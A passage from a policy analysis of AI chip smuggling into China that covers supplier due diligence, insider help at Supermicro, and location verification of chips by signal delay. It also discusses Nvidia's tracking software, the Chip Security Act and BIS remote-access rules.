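The hold therefore stopped Megaspeed from buying under its own name, but may not have stopped it from getting the servers through another company. A thousand servers need more than 11 MW, so Supermicro could have caught the substitution by asking the Japanese company where it would run them. But if the Japanese company had a large data centre, it could have answered convincingly. Nobody outside the group would have known that Megaspeed had just failed Supermicro's review.

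In the earlier illustrative example, producing a lease or power contract lowered a flagged buyer's chance of being a diverter from 12.5% to about 3%. If every diverter had an insider who supplied convincing documents, a flagged buyer with documents would have about a 14% chance of being a diverter, so the documents would no longer reassure the supplier at all.

Most diverters presumably have no accomplice inside the seller. The risk of inside help is greatest with the largest orders, because they bring in enough money to interest senior people and involve them in the negotiations. A supplier is also most likely to pay for an audit on these orders.

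Supermicro blames "three rogue individuals" for subverting its compliance process, The Straits Times reports, and says it blocked Megaspeed starting in February 2025. The holds and audits support part of this account, since a company that wanted the scheme to succeed would have little reason to order them. But Liaw was one of its most senior people, and in export-control cases an employee's knowledge can count as the company's. Supermicro's independent directors have since begun an investigation that also covers its wider trade compliance programme.

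A supplier can limit the damage by giving one part of the check to someone its managers can't overrule. For a very large order, that could be an auditor chosen and paid by the independent directors and told to contact landlords directly. The chipmaker can also make its own inquiries. In the Thai case, the chipmaker failed to verify the end user, which added to the server maker's doubts independently because the chipmaker wasn't relying on the seller's relationship with the buyer.

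An outside auditor who accepts the addresses, contacts and leases in the seller's file will probably reach the same conclusion as the insider who collected them.

### Who is missing from the court record

Charged cases are an unrepresentative sample of smuggling. Investigators are more likely to find people who discuss their plans in text messages, move money through American banks or try to buy from a seller who suspects them. Zheng, for example, allegedly wrote that nobody could use the group's conversation as evidence. More careful smugglers may not appear in the record, and they are probably also better at faking a facility. If so, testing the check only on charged cases would make it look more effective than it is.

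The record of charged cases may also be biased in the opposite direction, by leaving out many cases in which a check worked. When a supplier refuses an order because the buyer can't name a site, usually nobody commits a crime that a prosecutor can easily prove, and the refusal stays in the supplier's files. The Thai orders are an exception because investigators obtained the messages behind them. Successful smuggling is much more likely to lead to charges.

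These cases are also old by the industry's standards. In the Thai case, about two and a half years passed between the first order and the charges. Most of the chips in these cases left their sellers before or soon after BIS published its guidance in May 2025, so the cases can't show whether that guidance or the licensing rule of November 2026 has made suppliers more careful.

The most serious gap is that the six cases don't show how often honest buyers have a mismatch, because prosecutors have no reason to describe a company that looked suspicious and then proved to be genuine. In the earlier illustrative figures, raising the share of honest buyers with a mismatch from 10% to 30% lowered a flagged buyer's chance of being a diverter from 12.5% to 4.5%.

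Suppliers could measure the missing rate themselves. A supplier could pick 200 new buyers at random, ask each for a lease or power contract, and follow up until it was confident which were genuine. It could then count how many genuine buyers had at first seemed to lack capacity. If 20 of the 200 had, the estimate would be 10%, give or take about four percentage points, which is precise enough to rule out 30%. A supplier that followed BIS's advice on new customers would be questioning these buyers anyway.

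## What can a working data centre still hide, and what other evidence is needed?

Even if a supplier confirms that a buyer has leased a real hall with enough power for its whole order, the chips may still end up in China. The check shows that the chips could run in that hall, but not whether they will stay there, whether another order relies on the same power, or who will use them.

In the late 1980s, the International Atomic Energy Agency relied heavily on routine inspections of facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026). The agency later began to use a much broader range of information about each country. Avellar and Grunewald recommend a similar approach for AI chips, combining several imperfect checks so that a smuggler would have to defeat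 all of them.

### Chips that leave after the inspection

A buyer can install all 300 servers it ordered, pass the supplier's count, and sell 50 of them a month later. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a proposal for managing the security risks of advanced AI, recommends more visits by enforcement officers, who would notice that the chips on site no longer matched the declared inventory. It also suggests using tamper-evident cameras, which are used in nuclear verification, to confirm that the chips remain in place.

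If the buyer claims that the missing chips broke, a supplier can check that claim against normal failure rates. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing centre, whose operators replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, a buyer with 2,400 H100s would replace about 11 a year. The study was small, and a badly run data centre might have several times as many failures, but a buyer who reported 200 should have to produce the failed chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes verified disposal of every chip that its owner declares broken or obsolete, so that nobody can secretly resell it.

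BIS could also require owners to send chips in for inspection. Under Avellar and Grunewald's proposal, BIS would choose serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff there would check the chips and send them back.

Asking a buyer to return randomly chosen chips would help detect small diversions that would barely change its electricity bill. If a buyer had sold 400 of its 2,400 chips, a request for 20 at random would have a 97% chance of including at least one of the sold chips.

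A smuggler might be able to fly one chip back from Shenzhen in 48 hours, but recovering several from different customers would be much harder. Embassies would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a swapped serial number. Returning chips might also disrupt newer systems more, because the 72 chips in a Blackwell rack work as a single machine.

### One hall behind several orders

The same hall can support orders from one buyer to several server makers, or from several buyers who seem unrelated. Suppose five companies with the same hidden owner each show a different supplier a letter about the same 3.4 MW. The suppliers would see five unrelated customers, each with enough power.

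An honest landlord would probably expose this if all five suppliers called and asked how much power each tenant had reserved. But the landlord may be part of the scheme and conceal it, so someone else needs to compare the orders.

BIS already has some of this information. Licence applications and export filings record quantities and end users, but Avellar and Grunewald point out that these show cumulative shipments, not what is on site now. Only data centres that BIS has approved as validated end users must keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

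Under one proposal, exporters would upload a report on each large customer, including its facility addresses, to an online platform. Software would compare the reports with licences and shipping records and flag duplicates and mismatches. To catch the five companies, the reports would also have to state the power reserved at each address, so that BIS could compare the total reserved at a site with the power the site can supply.

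### Many small buyers or a few large ones

In *AI chip smuggling into China*, Grunewald and Aird (2023) described two ways to smuggle chips on a large scale. Many shell companies could each buy a small quantity from distributors, or a few companies posing as cloud providers could buy large quantities directly from Nvidia and server makers. They thought it about 80% likely that smugglers would have to use one or both routes to get more than 25,000 leading Nvidia chips a year. By one estimate, OpenAI used roughly that many A100s to train GPT-4.

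An infrastructure check can help detect front companies that pose as cloud providers. A company that orders 25,000 H100s has to show that it has about 35 MW of IT power, and few data centre landlords have that much available. The company may fake the documents, as the Supermicro defendants allegedly did, but the supplier can still try to verify that the claimed capacity exists.

The check does little to stop small shell companies. A company buying 80 chips would need ten servers and about 0.11 MW, which an ordinary colocation hall could provide. About 310 such companies could together buy 25,000 chips. At $200 per kilowatt a month, each could rent enough space for three months for about $68,000, less than 2% of the $4 million its chips would cost. A large front would pay the same proportion for space, so the shortage of large halls is a bigger obstacle to passing the check than the rent.

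Megaspeed and Supermicro dominate the publicly known cases, but evidence from inside China suggests that a good deal of trade happens on a smaller scale. Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Where sellers stated their stock, the average was about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for separate cards. A dealer could assemble 1,200 chips from fifteen orders of 80, so the stock's size doesn't show how the dealer bought it. Grunewald and Fist call these data patchy and probably unreliable.

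The 2023 forecast is also out of date. Grunewald and Aird estimated that a deliberate large-scale effort would obtain about 5,500 chips in 2025, with a range from 150 to 200,000. Megaspeed alone imported 136,000, though nobody has established how many of those were smuggled. The forecast relied partly on the assumption that chipmakers would find large orders from unexpected countries obviously suspicious. That was reasonable, but chipmakers can find an order suspicious and still accept a poor explanation for it.

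### Following chips through resellers

To catch split orders, someone has to add up the purchases of companies that look unrelated. Grunewald and Fist propose a notice to BIS when more than 100 chips change owner or location, so a shell company buying 80 would not trigger one. BIS could lower the limit, but it would then receive many more reports about honest start-ups. Counting everything a company and its known affiliates buy over a year would work better. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a 12-month total as one possible trigger for mandatory customer checks.

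A register of serial numbers would help investigators after chips turn up in the wrong place. If a server appeared in Shanghai, they could find its last recorded owner and ask where it went. But a shell company could falsely report that its chips are still in Malaysia, so BIS would still have to count or recall some of them to check.

Resellers are the hardest part of the supply chain to follow. Avellar and Grunewald name only a few major distributors, including TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, which mostly sell to a much larger network of small resellers. Nvidia and server makers generally aren't liable for what happens after a resale unless they knew the reseller planned to divert the chips. The reseller is liable, even if it is foreign, because US export controls still apply to the chips. That liability is hard to enforce abroad. BIS can impose a fine, but a criminal case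 may require extradition.

A supplier may therefore get better results from a contract that requires each reseller to report the next buyer's name and address and the chips' serial numbers before delivery, and to put the same duty on that buyer. A reseller that refused would get no more chips. This is a serious threat to a company that plans to stay in business, but not to one that intends to disappear after a single order.

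### A real data centre with restricted customers

A buyer can also keep all its chips where it promised and rent them to a Chinese company over the internet. Good infrastructure lowers the risk that chips will be moved, because servers that are installed and earning rent are expensive to remove and a count would reveal that they were gone. But it raises the risk of remote rental, because a Chinese AI developer looking for chips to rent wants a site with thousands of working chips, reliable power and a fast network.

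The legality of renting chips to such a customer depends on when, where and how much is rented. Before 19 November 2026, American rules generally allowed it, with the main exceptions concerning military intelligence and weapons of mass destruction. Megaspeed's leases to Alibaba are therefore not in themselves evidence of diversion. However, Morrison Foerster warns that in the new rule BIS made "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier deployments. BIS might not regard all of an operator's old Chinese contracts as lawful.

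Section 744.24 now requires a licence when a data centre abroad provides Chinese companies with more than about 760 H100s' worth of computing power. BIS decides these licence applications case by case.

The rule doesn't cover data centres in the United States. The Center for Technology and Statecraft, a research initiative, estimates that these provide about 13% of China's remote access to American AI chips (cited in Rogelberg, 2026, *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*). The center attributes most of that to ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok. It estimates that by the end of 2026 ByteDance will be renting the equivalent of about 60,000 top Blackwell chips (range 10,000 to 200,000) from American cloud companies. Some of this capacity may serve TikTok's American business rather than Chinese AI labs.

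Huang told senators there was "largely no difference" between using the chips remotely and possessing them, and called remote access "a feature of the last policy". He may be right about training a model, but a cloud provider or government can cut off access to a rented chip, while a smuggled chip stays in use until it fails. Rogelberg also cites the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, which suggests that Chinese companies prefer to rent chips in third countries because the US government can gather intelligence more easily inside the United States.

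### Checking owners and users

A server draws the same power whoever rents it, so electricity bills can't show remote access. A supplier therefore needs to know who owns the data centre's operator and who the operator's customers are.

Avellar and Grunewald recommend that exporters trace the owners, directors and large shareholders of high-risk buyers, then screen them against US lists of restricted companies. Commercial software can search company records for hidden links. These checks work best before a sale and are only as reliable as the records, so a smuggler might get past them by using a nominee owner in a country that keeps ownership secret. Ownership can also change after the check, as it may have at Megaspeed just before Nvidia made it a partner.

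Checking whether a company's business fits its order is cheaper but easier to defeat. Avellar and Grunewald give this method their lowest rating for effectiveness, because a smuggler can set up or buy a company whose business would justify the chips. A history of real customers and staff is harder to fake.

Once a data centre is running, an auditor can examine its bills and the logs that show which customers received which chips. The auditor must also check whether the customer named on the contract gives anyone else access, because the November rule covers indirect access. If a Singapore company rents 1,000 H100s and passes that access on to a developer in Beijing, the data centre is still providing computing power to a Chinese company.

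Even a careful auditor can miss computing power that a customer splits among several cloud companies. Suppose a Chinese developer rents 400 H100s from each of three companies. Each rental comes to about 6.3 million TPP, well below the 12 million threshold, although the total is about 19 million. If the data centres aren't linked and have no other Chinese customers, none of them crosses the threshold. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud companies share information about customers, as banks do to detect fraud. That would reveal the combined total, but BIS would have to change the rule to limit it.

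### How delay reveals a chip's location

Software could confirm a chip's location without a visit. A landmark server, a computer at a known place, sends the chip an unpredictable message. The chip signs its reply with a secret key that no other chip has. The server then checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

The delay limits how far the chip can be from the server because signals can't travel faster than light. In ordinary optical fibre, they cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond. The message has to go out and back, so each millisecond of total delay allows at most 100 kilometres between the two.

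Suppose the landmark is in Singapore and the buyer says its H100s are in Johor Bahru, about 30 kilometres away. Hainan, the nearest large part of China, is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore. The last distance column allows for faster links, such as radio, whose signals travel at nearly the speed of light in a vacuum.

| Total delay | Maximum distance through fibre | Maximum distance through any link | Could the chip be in Hainan? |
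|---|---|---|---|
| 2 milliseconds | 200 km | 300 km | No |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,000 km | 1,500 km | No |
| 25 milliseconds | 2,500 km | 3,750 km | Yes |

A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would need at least 38 milliseconds to reply through fibre. A fast enough reply can rule out China, but a slow one doesn't by itself prove that the chip is there. A chip in Johor Bahru could take just as long if the internet traffic followed an indirect route or the server was busy.

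*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains that using several landmarks can narrow the area. If the same chip replied to Singapore within 5 milliseconds and to Kuala Lumpur within 4, it would have to be within 500 kilometres of Singapore and 400 of Kuala Lumpur. That area includes most of peninsular Malaysia, but also part of Indonesia. The method can therefore easily distinguish a chip in Malaysia from one in China, but it can't show which of two halls in Johor contains the chip.

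Location checks need to be more accurate near a border. Taiwan is only about 130 kilometres from mainland China at its closest. A landmark next to a data centre on that stretch of Taiwan's coast would have to receive a reply through fibre within 1.3 milliseconds to rule out the mainland. Such accuracy may become more important. Konstantin Pilz, who co-wrote the report on Chinese remote access, told Rogelberg that smuggling networks will probably move to Japan, Taiwan and Europe as smuggling through Southeast Asia becomes more difficult.

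### What location software can miss

A smuggler can add delay to a timing-based location check. This can't make a distant chip look closer, but it can make the result too imprecise to be useful. A private fibre line can make a chip in China look closer than it is if the check is based on ordinary, slower internet routes. A test based on the physical limit on signal speed would avoid that error, but it would still fail if someone took control of the landmark server and falsified the times.

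Location software also can't find a chip that is switched off or disconnected. If most of Megaspeed's Blackwells were sitting in Malaysian warehouses, they could not have replied to a location check, and neither could chips running in a Chinese data centre with no outside connection. A missing reply is therefore a reason to inspect a chip in person or recall it, but it doesn't prove that the owner sold it.

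A location test also does not show who is using the chip. A server in Johor would pass even if a Chinese developer were renting it in breach of section 744.24.

The method would cost little by the industry's standards. Avellar and Grunewald cite an estimate of under $1 million to develop the on-chip software and $2.5–12.5 million a year for the landmark servers. The highest annual figure would buy 250 H100s at $50,000 each. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method highly effective and mention a rudimentary prototype that worked on H100s, but they based their ratings on judgement, not experiments. Tests in which skilled engineers tried to fool the system would be better evidence.

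### Nvidia's location software

Nvidia's own location tool is part of Fleet Intelligence, software it now plans to require for neoclouds based outside the United States. Nvidia originally presented the software as an optional way for data centres to monitor the health of their chips. TechInformed, citing Reuters, reports that customers install it themselves and that it estimates location partly from how long it takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia planned to enable the location feature first on Blackwell chips, which have stronger security functions than earlier chips.

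The software became generally available in May 2026, free, for Blackwell, Vera Rubin and the H100's generation of chips, according to Converge Digest (2026). By late November it covered more than 100,000 chips, less than a quarter of Epoch AI's central estimate of the number already smuggled into China.

Optional software won't catch many smugglers, because they can decline to install it. It becomes much more useful if Nvidia makes it a condition of sale and compares the results with its sales records. If a neocloud bought 2,400 chips and the software detects only 2,000, Nvidia knows to ask about the other 400. Nvidia would have to do this for resellers' customers as well as neoclouds, or shell companies could avoid the requirement by claiming to be in another business.

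### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon make location checks compulsory. The House's final version of the annual defence bill includes the Chip Security Act, and lawmakers were on track to pass the bill within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The bill was not yet law on 9 December 2026. McGuire told Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) that it would also make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips (*US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*).

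Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 and have changed it several times since. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. One version, published by the House Select Committee on China, would give Commerce 180 days after enactment to require location verification on covered chips before export. An August 2025 version, published by the House Rules Committee (2025), would allow a year. An amendment by the House bill's sponsor, Huizenga (2026), would start with an assessment of which security mechanisms could reliably detect illegal diversion.

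How companies may comply matters more than the deadline. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes a draft that would accept facility inspections, signed company statements or signals from the chips. If a signed statement is enough, the Act will give suppliers little extra help with buyers who are willing to lie. Signals from the chips would be much harder to fake than a statement.

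Other provisions of the House bill could help whichever method companies choose. The bill would let Commerce keep a record of each covered chip's location and end user, and require licence holders to supply the information, according to PolicyRisk's summary. That would create the register that BIS now lacks. Chipmakers would also have to report possible diversion to restricted buyers, according to *Pass the Chip Security Act*, a Washington Examiner editorial supporting the bill.

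### Who should have to know where the chips are?

Grunewald and Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), would give much of the responsibility to chip companies and their distributors, which would investigate customers more thoroughly, require companies further down the supply chain to do the same, and report their methods to BIS. They also want chip designers to add location software and Congress to reward whistleblowers. A similar whistleblower programme for violations of securities law has helped the US government collect between $7 billion and $22 billion in penalties since 2011.

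Nvidia can't force a foreign reseller to open its books, and a dishonest customer can lie to Nvidia as easily as to a server maker. These problems matter much more when 80 chips pass through three resellers than when a cloud company wants to buy tens of thousands of chips and needs Nvidia's approval for its next order.

Nvidia maintains that no company can stop smuggling alone, and it has opposed building controls into its chips. In August 2025, it warned that kill switches and backdoors would be a "gift" to hackers and hostile actors (Taipei Times, 2025). The Chinese government had summoned the company a week earlier over American proposals to track chips, so Nvidia also had a commercial reason to reassure its Chinese customers.

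Nvidia's security concern about kill switches is reasonable, because anyone who gained control of a remote off switch could shut down data centres. The concern also has a basis in a real proposal. Reuters reported that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former chip designer, originally wanted to prevent unlicensed chips from starting. But the Chip Security Act's main requirement is location verification, and the objection to kill switches doesn't apply to that, because a chip can confirm its location by signing a message without accepting any command to shut down.

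Lawmakers who support the Act want to require tracking by law. Every chipmaker covered by the law would then have to comply, so none would lose customers to a rival with looser rules. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, objected in March 2026 that the tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

The claim that tracking is infeasible now looks weak. Foster said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America. Nvidia did not confirm this, but has since decided to require its own location software for some customers. The industry's complaint that the technology is untested is stronger. A rushed requirement could lock in a method that smugglers soon learn to evade, so Commerce should test several methods against people trying to defeat them before it chooses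 one.

BIS spreads the duty more widely in its November rule, which requires chip exporters, data centres and foreign chip factories to investigate their customers. Licence terms published in the Federal Register in January 2026 already require some buyers in China to screen their customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

Including data centres makes sense because an exporter can't see who logs in to a server after the sale. But a data centre that reports a large customer may lose most of its income, and BIS has few officers abroad to check whether it has failed to report one. BIS could partly address this by requiring independent audits of large sites and choosing the auditors itself. The exemption for data centres in the United States is harder to defend if the aim is to limit how much computing power Chinese developers can use, because a Blackwell chip in Virginia is as useful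 to them as one in Johor.
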